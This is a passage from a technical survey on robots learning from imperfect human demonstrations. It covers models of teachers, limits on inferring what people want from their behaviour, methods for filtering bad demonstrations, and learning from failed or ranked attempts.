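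People also get better with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling human error assume a person's behaviour stays fixed, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. The students who cleaned a whiteboard with Pepper's arm improved markedly over their first three sessions, so no single value of β would have described them throughout.

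### People who teach on purpose

People who guide a robot usually know that they are teaching it, and this may change how they move. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply try to do the task well, and pedagogic if they choose movements that make the objective clear. They ask which kind of person a robot should assume it is learning from when it can't tell.

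In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, so a literal person takes each one half the time, whereas a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both people use the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two rules and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it calculates a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%, that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability is 100%.

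So a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one is too hesitant, while a robot that makes the opposite mistake can become certain of a ban that doesn't exist. Milli and Dragan prove that the second robot never does better on average than the first. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the robots that assume each of them, and U how well a pair does:

U(H₁,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₁)

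The left-hand inequality holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, teaches the literal robot at least as well as a literal person does. The right-hand one holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and they were more likely to visit several safe colours or loop back over safe tiles.

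As the proof implies, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still came out ahead in the simulation, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

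A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily help a robot infer what they want. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the participants' moves much better, but a robot using it was no better at inferring their objectives. Milli and Dragan also construct a small case in which the model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse inferences. The robot wrongly assumes that two objectives are equally common, although one occurs twice as often in the data, and the less accurate model happens to offset that error.

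These results suggest that hand-guided robots should simply assume people do the task as well as they can, even though most people know they are teaching. However, the participants were moving around a grid on a screen, without a heavy robot arm to distract them.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

It would be convenient if a robot could work out a teacher's biases and objective together, given enough demonstrations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that it can't do so without further assumptions. They describe a person by an objective R and a planner p, which turns an objective into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The robot sees only the behaviour:

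π = p(R)

Any objective can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour π, since a planner can return π whatever the objective is. If a waiter tilts the cup in every demonstration, each of these pairs fits the demonstrations perfectly.

| What the waiter wants | How the waiter acts on it |
|---|---|
| A level cup | Competently, but can't level the arm |
| Exactly the movements they made | Perfectly |
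| Nothing in particular | Always makes these movements regardless |
| To avoid exactly these movements | Always does the opposite of what they want |

More demonstrations don't help, because the proof already assumes the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This problem is therefore worse than the one with the mug and the lamp, where moving the lamp was enough to tell the two objectives apart.

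Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably reveal what the waiter wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the objective and the planner. The explanations in the last three rows of the table need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of the waiter would need a longer program, because it would have to specify which movements are difficult and how strongly each bias affects them. Simplicity can't even rule out that the waiter wants the opposite of what they seem to want, because reversing both the objective and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

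The proof covers the three odd explanations and holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account must be longer. In support, they point out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that even one person's view varies from one occasion to another. They also note that people can judge each other's intentions and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A robot would need some of these assumptions too.

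### Assumptions that make learning possible

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how well a robot could learn a person's biases with only a few assumptions. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows the person's objective in some of the tasks.

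A neural network replaced the planner. When some objectives were known, the program trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour from them. It then froze the network and adjusted the unknown objectives until the network's output matched the person's behaviour in the other tasks. When no objectives were known, the program started with a network trained on optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the objectives together.

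The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving through grids. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half also acted with random noise. The table shows the share of the available reward that a robot collected when it planned with the objective it had inferred, averaged over all 12 agents.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Reward collected |
|---|---|
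| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Unknown bias, with some objectives known | 89.5% |
| Unknown bias, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown bias, not necessarily close to optimal | 2.6% |

The last row shows the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Without a reason to prefer sensible planners, the program could match the behaviour and still infer an almost worthless objective.

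Learning the bias had a drawback, because the network only approximated planning. When the demonstrator really was optimal, the network that had learned from known objectives collected 86.9% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for a program with an exact model of planning. Shah and colleagues also used 8,000 demonstrations in each experiment, far more than anyone could give by hand. Bobu's calibration is a more practical use of known objectives. The researchers told people what to correct, so they could find out how people push before the robot had to infer what a push was meant to correct.

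### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be exact, so a robot's designers need to know how much a small error in the model can affect the objective the robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the effect can be large. For any recording of continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, but whose objective is far from the one the robot infers. The example is contrived, because this person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording.

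They also prove a more encouraging result, which needs an extra condition called strong log-concavity:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c)D

θ̃ is the robot's inferred weights and θ\* the person's real ones. D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model, averaged over the situations the person reaches, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the largest error that the robot can make on average. Roughly, the condition means that if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy it, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

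To test this on human behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was. Its estimates improved as the researchers made its model of the player more like the imitation and less like an expert, and they saw no sign that a small mistake in the model could ruin the result. But the robot had to infer only one number, which is much easier than weighing several features of a movement against each other.

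Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error as a distance between weights, because weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but rank all paths in opposite orders. They instead compare how objectives rank possible behaviour, and their conclusion is more pessimistic. Under the standard models, even a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in the objective. Tiny mistakes about how the world responds to actions, or about the discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay), can be just as harmful.

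The discount rate is the easiest case to work through. If we assign each situation s an arbitrary number h(s), we can add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With a discount rate of γ, these additions cancel from one step to the next, so they don't affect what the person does. A robot that assumes this rate therefore can't tell whether they are part of the objective. If the true rate is γ′, they no longer cancel, and each step leaves (γ − γ′)h(s′). With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.98 and h(s′) = 1,000, that is 10 points. Because h can be arbitrarily large, these leftover amounts can outweigh the real objective.

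The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that a single objective fits the data best, and they limit the average error. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every candidate objective, including strange ones with an enormous h. They suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true objective remains among them. A robot arm with three hand-picked features has few strange candidates, but it is also more likely to lack the feature the waiter cares about.

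Even with recent theory, a robot still needs a good model of its teacher. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't behave as a program assumes, the program still recovers a well-defined reward, but it may not be the teacher's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related ambiguity, in which the same behaviour fits several beliefs about how the world works. A waiter who swings the cup wide of a laptop may want to keep the cup far from it, or may wrongly think that the robot's arm is about to hit the laptop.

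*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more optimistic result for small mistakes. If a demonstrator acts in every environment as if they had a slightly different objective, then with enough data the inferred reward works about as well in a new environment as the demonstrator would. This could apply to a waiter who cares a little too much about keeping the cup low, but probably not to one who tilts the cup only where the arm is stiff, because that error comes from the arm's posture and will change with the next robot or table.

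## Can bad demonstrations be found before the robot learns from them?

An engineer who spots a poor demonstration before training can discard it or ask the teacher for another. The simplest check is to have the robot repeat the recorded movement. Engineers can also check the recording for signs of poor handling or compare it with the rest of the data. The most direct methods estimate how each demonstration affects a trained policy, but they work only after the robot has learned from the bad ones.

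### Replaying the recording

Someone can test a demonstration by resetting the scene, replaying the recorded motion on the arm, and checking whether the task succeeds. This requires no learning program or theory of good movement. It catches recordings in which the gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it, and some in which the task succeeded only because a person was steadying the arm.

A single replay isn't very informative. A recording that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing one replay, but only a 12.5% chance of passing three. But replaying 100 demonstrations three times means resetting the scene 300 times, and some recordings are too risky to repeat, as a few of Vanc's were.

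Replay can also reject a good demonstration, as when Li's robot failed to press a sanitizer pump that the person had pressed correctly.

A poor demonstration can also pass, such as one that moves a cup to the right place by a long detour. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) give the example of teaching a robot to put a spoon in a rack. Some people pick the spoon up by the edge of its bowl, or drop it in from above. Both can work for a person, but a policy that copies them may often fail. A replay in an unchanged scene could easily miss this, because the spoon is exactly where it was when the grip was recorded.

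### Measuring the movement

A program can calculate measures of handling from the log alone. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, use ten. The simplest is path length, the distance that the robot's hand travels:

Σ ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

x_t is the position of the hand at reading t. Detours and false starts make the total larger. The paper prints each distance squared, but then a slower movement along the same path would score lower. A one-metre path would score 0.01 in 100 equal steps and 0.005 in 200.

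Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and shaky or hesitant movement has a lot of it. The measure adds up its square:

Σ ‖x‴_t‖²

x‴ is the third derivative of position. If a teacher follows the same path at half the speed, the jerk at each point is an eighth as large and the total is about 1/32, so a slow teacher can look smooth. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, also object that jerk counts against every contact. A hand that presses a button has to stop suddenly, however skilled the teacher is.

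The third measure shows how far the joints stay from their limits:

Σ_t Π_d 4(q_d − q_d⁻)(q_d⁺ − q_d) / (q_d⁺ − q_d⁻)²

q_d is the angle of joint d, and q_d⁻ and q_d⁺ are its limits. The fraction is 1 when a joint is in the middle of its range, 0.36 when it is nine-tenths of the way across, and 0 at either limit. Π means multiplying the fractions for all the joints, so a single joint at its limit brings the whole product to zero.

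Manipulability is the index from the discussion of the neglected elbow, which falls to zero at a singularity. Here it uses the Jacobian J:

Σ_t √det(J_t J_tᵀ)

The last two measures are sums over the recording, so they also grow with its length. For the flat arm with two 40-centimetre segments, 100 readings with the elbow at a right angle add up to 16. But 1,500 readings with the elbow 4 degrees from straight add up to about 17, although the arm is close to a singularity throughout the second recording. Averages are better for comparing recordings of different lengths.

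None of these measures has a natural threshold for a good demonstration. A path round an obstacle has to be longer than a direct one, and the only way to reach a button may bring a joint close to its limit. Sakr and colleagues therefore ignore the absolute values and look at how much they vary between one person's demonstrations.

### Do consistent teachers produce better robots?

They tested this in two experiments with hand-guided robots. In the first, 24 people, about 73% of them with no robotics experience, taught a PR2 to press buttons. The task resembled the one in the 2022 study by Sakr and colleagues, but used only one face of the box. Each person demonstrated all nine buttons three times in one session and three times in another, one to three days later, which gave 144 sets of nine demonstrations.

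In the second study, 30 people taught a UR5, an industrial arm, to pick up a bottle from four positions, carry it under an obstacle and set it down. A third had never physically interacted with a robot. The bottle was sealed, and the liquid counted as spilled if it rose past a mark 2 cm above its resting level. Each person did the task, practised from the hardest position, then did the task again, which gave 60 sets of demonstrations.

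For each set, the researchers subtracted the lowest value of each measure from the highest. They put these ranges on a common scale and used a clustering algorithm, k-means, to divide the sets into two groups. They called the group with mostly smaller ranges consistent. The algorithm was not given any information about whether a robot could learn from the demonstrations.

They then trained a separate task-parameterised mixture model on each set. For the bottle task, they also trained a diffusion model, which generated an entire path at once.

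| Task and learning program | Positions tested | Success, consistent sets | Success, inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, mixture model | Demonstrated | 76% | 24% |
| | New | 63% | 22% |
| Bottle, mixture model | Demonstrated | 79% | 25% |
| | New | 81% | 49% |
| Bottle, diffusion model | Demonstrated | 84% | 70% |
| | New | 26% | 22% |

Consistency made a large difference with the mixture model and a smaller one with the diffusion model, where the difference on new positions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). Sakr and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's poor results on new positions to overfitting, since it had only four demonstrations.

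The figures for the bottle are average scores rather than ordinary success rates. Once the robot had picked up the bottle, half of its score depended on picking it up and placing it correctly, and the other half on low jerk, low acceleration and keeping the bottle upright. Because the score partly measures smooth movement, its relationship to jerk in the demonstrations is less surprising.

Path length and jerk were most strongly related to success in both experiments. On the button task, path length measured in joint angles varied about eight times as much in the inconsistent sets as in the consistent ones, while the curvature of the path varied almost equally in both. Effort, the sum of the squared joint torques, mattered more on the button task. Distance from the joint limits mattered more on the bottle task, probably because people had to get the arm under the obstacle.

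These results concern whole sets of demonstrations. A range depends only on the two most extreme demonstrations, so one bad recording can make the other eight look inconsistent, and the label doesn't show which one is bad. Inconsistent sets were also most common in the first round of button pressing, when beginners may have had other problems, such as poor arm postures, that did as much harm as the inconsistency. Sakr and colleagues describe the link as an association and suggest controlled experiments to find the cause.

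### What the 70% and 89% measure

According to the paper's abstract, the consistency measures predicted 70% and 89% of task success rates in the two experiments, and estimated success on new positions with 76% and 91% accuracy. These percentages are values of R², the share of the variation in success that a regression equation accounts for, not the share of sets whose success the measures predicted correctly. An R² of 0.70 means that the equation's squared errors add up to 30% of what they would be if it predicted the average success rate for every set.

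| Task | Positions tested | Sets | Terms in the equation | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Demonstrated | 144 | 25 | 0.702 | 0.639 |
| | New | 144 | 27 | 0.756 | 0.699 |
| Bottle | Demonstrated | 60 | 15 | 0.886 | 0.847 |
| | New | 60 | 19 | 0.907 | 0.862 |

The researchers used stepwise regression, which adds and removes terms to improve the fit. The candidate terms included the range of each measure, the consistency label, squares, and products of two of these. For the bottle task, nine measures and the label can form 45 products, but there were only 60 sets to fit, so some combinations will fit well by chance. Adjusted R² accounts for the number of terms in the final equation, but not for the other terms the program tried.

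Sakr and colleagues don't report testing the equation on sets it wasn't fitted to, for example by fitting it to some people's sets and predicting the success of the others. The high values therefore show that the measures can describe these 54 people's results, but not how well they would predict another person's. The comparison between consistent and inconsistent sets doesn't depend on these equations and is better evidence that consistency is worth measuring.

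### Smooth and predictable demonstrations

Other methods score demonstrations one at a time. Kulkarni and colleagues borrow a measure of smoothness from rehabilitation medicine, spectral arc length. A program breaks the speed of the hand down into slow and fast oscillations, draws a curve of their strength, and measures the length of the curve:

−Σ √((f_k − f_{k−1})² + (L_k − L_{k−1})²)

f_k is a frequency and L_k is the logarithm of its strength. Scores closer to zero indicate smoother movement. Their second measure divides the recording wherever the gripper's contact changes, fits a simple curve to each part, and calculates how far the hand strayed from it. This avoids penalising the teacher for the sudden changes that contact requires.

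On a simulated task with two robot arms, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations had a 16% higher success rate than one trained on all of them. On a real block-pushing task, using the second measure to select half the data raised the success rate by 20%.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, also break the movement down into frequencies, but they use the hand's position and add up the power at every frequency. They treat a high total as a sign of jerky movement. However, by Parseval's theorem, this total depends only on the number of positions and their distances from the origin, not on their order. The positions 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both score 8, although the hand goes back and forth in the first sequence and moves only once in the second.

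The score still worked well in their tests. They applied it to the recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues had collected by remote control, which are labeled from 1 for the least skilled operators to 3 for the most skilled. After the method removed half of the demonstrations of the nut task, the rest had an average label of 2.47, compared with 1.99 for random removal and 2.67 for the best possible choice. The length of the recordings may explain this, because the inexperienced operators were much slower on this task. Removing the longest recordings might have worked about as well.

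Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, look for demonstrations that are easy to learn from. Their method, DemInf, estimates how much a robot's situation reveals about the action that the person took:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A|S) measures how unpredictable they are once the situation is known. Suppose a robot faces two equally common situations. If the teacher always goes left in one and right in the other, the difference H(A) − H(A|S) is 1 bit. If the teacher picks a direction at random, the difference is 0. It is also 0 if the teacher always goes left, because the robot could then ignore the situation.

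DemInf trains networks to compress camera images and short sequences of actions into a few numbers each. For every moment in a demonstration, it then counts how many other moments have similar situations and how many have similar actions, and uses the counts to estimate that moment's contribution to the mutual information I(S;A). It averages these contributions over each demonstration and removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages. Removing single moments instead would be a mistake, because the moment when the gripper closes is essential even though its timing is hard to predict.

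The researchers tested DemInf on remotely controlled robots, partly with data from novices who had tried a two-armed robot called ALOHA in a public setting. On Mandlekar's can task, filtering improved a simple cloned policy by more than 10% compared with training on everything. On a real task of putting a pen in a cup, however, training on everything worked slightly better, even though half of the demonstrations were deliberately bad.

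Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that DemInf can favour pauses, because a still arm is easy to predict. It might therefore give high scores to the idle openings that kept Cowling's robot from starting. They recommend removing pauses first and making sure every demonstration completes the task.

### The same mistake every time

Suppose one person carries a cup along paths of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, while another makes the same pointless detour every time, with paths of 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres. The second person's range is a quarter of the first's, so the worse teacher scores higher on consistency.

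Predictability has the same weakness. Kulkarni and colleagues explain the benefit of filtering by splitting a cloned policy's average squared error into two parts:

error = E‖π(s) − μ(s)‖² + E[Var(a|s)]

π(s) is the policy's action in situation s, and μ(s) is the average action that people took there. The second term is the variation in people's actions, which no amount of training can remove. Filtering out erratic demonstrations reduces it. But a teacher who always stops 3 cm short of the coaster adds nothing to the second term, and the policy can reduce the first to zero by stopping 3 cm short as well.

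Sakr and colleagues partly address this objection by saying that a longer path may be deliberate, for example to make the robot's goal clear to someone watching. They count such a path as high quality if the person repeats it reliably. They also argue that consistency usually indicates a skilled demonstrator and that failed early attempts tend to vary a lot. Their results support this as a general tendency. But models trained on consistent sets still failed on 24% of the demonstrated buttons, and the argument about deliberate detours doesn't help an engineer recognise accidental ones.

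To find a repeated mistake, someone has to compare the demonstration with outside information, such as where the coaster is. An observer can do this during a replay if they know what the teacher was supposed to achieve.

### Judging demonstrations by what the robot does

Some methods get this outside information by letting the robot try the task. In Demo-SCORE, Chen and colleagues train a policy on every demonstration and save several versions of it during training. Each version attempts the task, and someone records which attempts succeed. Small networks learn to predict from the robot's state whether an attempt will succeed, and the program keeps the network that does best on attempts by the last version of the policy. That network scores every moment of the original demonstrations. The program discards demonstrations whose average score is too low and trains a new policy on the rest.

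On a simulated task of putting a square nut on a peg, this raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. The rate still reached 92.0% when the networks were trained on only ten attempts from each version. The demonstrations came from one skilled operator and from scripts, so they contained different strategies rather than beginners' mistakes.

The researchers also tested the method on a real ALOHA robot, which people control by moving a second pair of arms. Success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks. For picking up a strawberry, the method tended to discard demonstrations in which the robot approached it from above rather than from the side, a difference that a person might not think important. On a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the success rate rose from zero to 20%. The method normally needs some successes to learn from, so for this task the researchers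 gave partial credit for completing parts of it.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trace the robot's successes and failures back to individual demonstrations. The policy attempts the task, and each attempt τ gets a return R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The score of a demonstration ξ is

Ψ(ξ) = E[(R(τ)/H) Σ Σ I((s′,a′),(s,a))]

Here (s′,a′) is a situation and action from the attempt, (s,a) is one from the demonstration, and H is the number of steps. The action influence, I, estimates how much more likely the policy would have been to choose a′ if training had given slightly more weight to (s,a). The program calculates I from the network's gradients, without retraining the network for each demonstration.

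Suppose a demonstration's influence, after dividing by H, adds up to 3 in one successful attempt, 2 in another and 8 in a failed one. Its score is (3 + 2 − 8)/3 = −1. The demonstration is a candidate for removal because its influence on the failure was greater than its influence on the two successes combined.

Demonstrations rated as high quality can still teach a robot a strategy that fails. In one test, a robot had to move a bin under a shelf, and 80 demonstrations slid it there while 40 picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality, so the policy trained on its selection still slid the bin. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and its policies succeeded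 84% to 88% of the time. Demo-SCORE couldn't work in this test because it had no successful attempts to compare with the failures.

CUPID also found the white-background demonstrations that had misled the robot in the bookshelf example. Agia and colleagues used 25 attempts for each real task and 100 for each simulated one. Calculating the scores takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the method doesn't determine how many demonstrations to remove.

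Sometimes it is best not to remove any demonstrations. On the simulated nut task, removing almost any demonstration made a diffusion policy worse, although Hejna and colleagues had improved a simpler policy by filtering demonstrations of the same task. A more capable learning program may learn from recordings that would harm a simpler one. Even so, π0, a large pretrained policy, also did better on two real tasks when it learned from demonstrations that CUPID had selected.

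A successor, *Quality over Quantity* (2026), calculates each recorded action's influence on a separate set of validation demonstrations. It scores the action by its largest influence on any of them, because averaging over all of them gave noisy results. But if the same teacher provides the validation set, a habitual mistake will appear there too, and the method may score it highly. According to *TUCO* (2026), other recent methods score single frames or short segments of a demonstration, or focus on the phases that involve contact.

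Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations given by remote control. CUPID's simulated tests used Mandlekar's data, and Agia and colleagues do not say how people controlled the real arm. Sojib and colleagues worked with five older adults at a retirement facility, the kind of people who might teach a robot at home, but these teachers used a space mouse and virtual reality to show the robot how to open a microwave. Kulkarni and colleagues included hand guidance when they compared ways of collecting data. *Consistency Matters* is the main test of whether such measures work on people who guide an arm by hand.

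### The only recovery in the data

Suppose a waiter gives 20 demonstrations, and the cup slips in one. The waiter stops, moves the gripper back, takes a better hold and carries on. This recording has the longest path and probably the most jerk, and its actions are the hardest to predict from the others. Every measure of smoothness or consistency would mark it for removal, even though it is the only one that shows the robot what to do when the cup slips.

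Researchers recognise that filtering out demonstrations can remove useful variety. Kulkarni and colleagues say that filtering helps only if the remaining demonstrations still cover the situations that matter for the task. Sakr and colleagues argue that consistent teachers can still provide useful variety by starting from different places and aiming for different goals. Their argument covers planned variety, but not accidents such as dropping a cup. Chen and colleagues accept that their method may leave the robot with experience of fewer situations, and recommend it only for the final stage of training.

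CUPID could in principle detect the recovery's value, but only if the cup slips during the robot's attempts. If it slips in one attempt in 50 on average, there is a 60% chance that it won't slip in 25 attempts, and a 13% chance that it won't in 100. If it never slips, the recovery's score would be based only on attempts where it wasn't needed.

Keeping every recovery doesn't always help either. A robot that rarely drops a rope, for example, gains little from learning how to pick it up again. Agia and colleagues also taught a robot to tie a rope in a figure of eight, using demonstrations of four levels of quality. The lower levels included retries and recoveries, and the policy did better when the researchers removed many of those demonstrations.

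## Can a robot learn the right thing from flawed demonstrations?

Discarding a poor demonstration also discards whatever the teacher did well in it. A learning program can instead keep flawed demonstrations and try to correct for them, but it needs some way to distinguish the mistakes from the task. It can compare the demonstrations, or people can tell it which attempts failed, which were better, or what the robot is still doing wrong. Mistakes that every teacher makes are the hardest to correct, because they look like part of the task.

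### Shorter paths from wobbly ones

*Robot Programming by Human Demonstration* (Delson, 1994) describes an early method that needs only the demonstrations. A person carries an object past fixed obstacles several times, always passing each obstacle on the same side, so the space between the person's paths contains no obstacles. The robot can take the shortest route through that space, even if the person never took it.

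The proof uses a straight line through an obstacle and the number of times each of two paths crosses the part of the line on one side of the obstacle. Delson defines two paths as passing on the same side if both counts are odd or both are even, so their total is even. Someone who follows that part of the line from far away to the obstacle starts outside the space between the paths and enters or leaves it at every crossing. After an even number of crossings they are outside again, so the obstacle is outside too.

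In one test, a person moved a sphere between obstacles ten times. Their paths averaged 547 mm, and the shortest was 507 mm. Delson's program found a 449 mm path that stayed 2.5 mm inside the edges of the demonstrated space, and a robot followed it without touching anything. The person used a hand-held gripper fitted with sensors, so they did not have to move a heavy arm. The method checks only the path of the gripper and the object, so the robot's elbow could still hit something.

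Delson uses inconsistency between demonstrations to find where the robot can move freely, whereas the filters in the previous section treat it as a warning. The more the person's path varies, the more free space the robot finds, and it finds none if the person repeats exactly the same path. The robot therefore can't remove a detour that the person makes every time, because the direct route lies outside the demonstrated space. The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds. Even when they all do, the space between two paths can contain an obstacle, such as a vase that the person passes once on the left and once on the right.

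Assembly is harder because people adjust their movements when a part is slightly out of place, and the robot should copy those adjustments. Delson separates them from wobbles by checking whether a change in the movement matches a misalignment the person could have felt. This check required the demonstrators to adjust to misaligned parts using position and force, which the gripper recorded, rather than sight. They therefore had no reason to make adjustments that could not be traced to the recordings.

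*Coping with Demonstration Suboptimality in Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Chen, 2001) describes a program that combines pieces of different demonstrations of fitting a spindle onto its supports. The program divides the task into numbered states, according to how the supports restrict the spindle's movement, and estimates the shapes of the contact surfaces from the recordings. In one demonstration the spindle went from state 7 through state 8 to state 27, and in another it went from 38 through 8 to 54. The program worked out how to go from 7 through 8 to 54, which nobody had demonstrated.

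It then scores each step on factors such as time, reliability and effort, and chooses the sequence with the best total score. In tests on a robot, the chosen sequences improved performance. Chen acknowledges that the program can fail to find a valid path, and that its model of the surfaces is less accurate where people rarely went. If everyone avoids an easy way of tilting the spindle because it feels awkward, the program has little data from which to discover it.

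### Attempts that failed

People often fail at a difficult task several times before they succeed, and researchers usually throw the failed attempts away. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) use them as examples of what the robot should not do.

They tested the idea on two tasks that people taught by guiding a robot's arm. In one, the robot had to flick a foam block so that it stood on end. The block fell back if the robot flicked it too gently and toppled over if the robot flicked it too hard. In the other, the robot had to launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. The robot started with two failed demonstrations of each task.

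From these, the program estimates the range of speeds that people used at each position of the arm. An ordinary statistical model would then move the arm at the average speed, which makes sense if people's attempts are scattered around the right answer. If all the attempts failed, the average may fail too. Grollman and Billard therefore replace each bell curve with a curve that has a dip in the middle:

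D(x) = 2N(x; μ, wide) − N(x; μ, narrow)

Here x is a possible speed, μ is the average demonstrated speed, and the two terms are bell curves with different widths. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the wide one has 2, D is zero at the average and highest about 1.9 above and below it. The robot moves at a speed where D peaks, so it tries going faster or slower than people did. In more than one dimension, the peak becomes a ring, which explains the name "donut".

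The depth of the dip depends on how much people's speeds varied:

ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V)

V measures the variation, and ε sets how far the robot explores. When V is 0.1, ε is 0.09 and the robot moves much as people did. When V is 9, ε is 0.9 and the robot mostly avoids the average. If the robot's attempt fails, the program adds that attempt to the data and tries again.

Grollman and Billard (2012) report in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* that the robot needed an average of 4.2 attempts to stand the block up and 6.7 to get the ball in the basket. People doing the same tasks through the robot needed 5.2 and 3.5 attempts. When the researchers also gave the robot a score for each attempt, it needed about as many attempts (4.3 and 7.7).

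Each of these tasks involved moving only one joint. In simulated tasks with up to four settings to choose, such as the speed and angle of a minigolf shot, the method often did worse than searching around the person's last failed attempt. On a difficult task with only one right answer, that simple search took an average of 335 attempts with one person's data, while a version that avoided all of the person's failures took 6,547. With another person's data, avoiding the failures worked better. Rai, de Chambrier and Billard later used a related method to teach a robot ping pong (*Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, 2013). The robot learned faster from people's failures than from random attempts.

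In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2011) state that the method assumes people are trying to do the task and to correct their failures. If so, the parts of a movement that stay the same across failed attempts are probably right, and the parts that vary are probably wrong. But if someone flicks the block too slowly every time, at nearly the same speed, the program will wrongly treat that speed as probably right. Because the speed varies so little, the robot will barely explore other speeds and is likely to repeat the mistake.

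Grollman and Billard suggest that people could direct the robot's search by grading its attempts as better, worse or unchanged. A person may be able to give these grades even if they can't do the task or write down a scoring rule.

### Ranking the attempts

If people can rank demonstrations from worst to best, a robot may be able to do better than all of them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for an objective that makes the demonstrations seem close to ideal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their program, T-REX, trains a neural network to give better demonstrations higher total rewards, using the formula

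P(B better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the network gives the two demonstrations. If they are 2 and 4, the formula gives an 88% probability that B is better. Training adjusts the network to make the actual ranking as probable as possible. The robot then learns by trial and error to earn as much of this reward as it can.

Suppose a waiter tilts a coffee cup by 30, 20 and 10 degrees in three demonstrations, and ranks them in that order, from worst to best. A program that tries to match all three would tilt the cup by about 20 degrees. A program that learns from the ranking can infer that less tilt is better, and may then hold the cup level, which the waiter never did.

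Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game they recorded 12 demonstrations from an AI player at different stages of its training, and ranked them by their true scores. The policies trained with T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout they averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. They scored nothing in Hero, where the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

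T-REX was also trained on recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, and beat the best player in three of five games. When people instead ranked videos of the AI player's demonstrations, they ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

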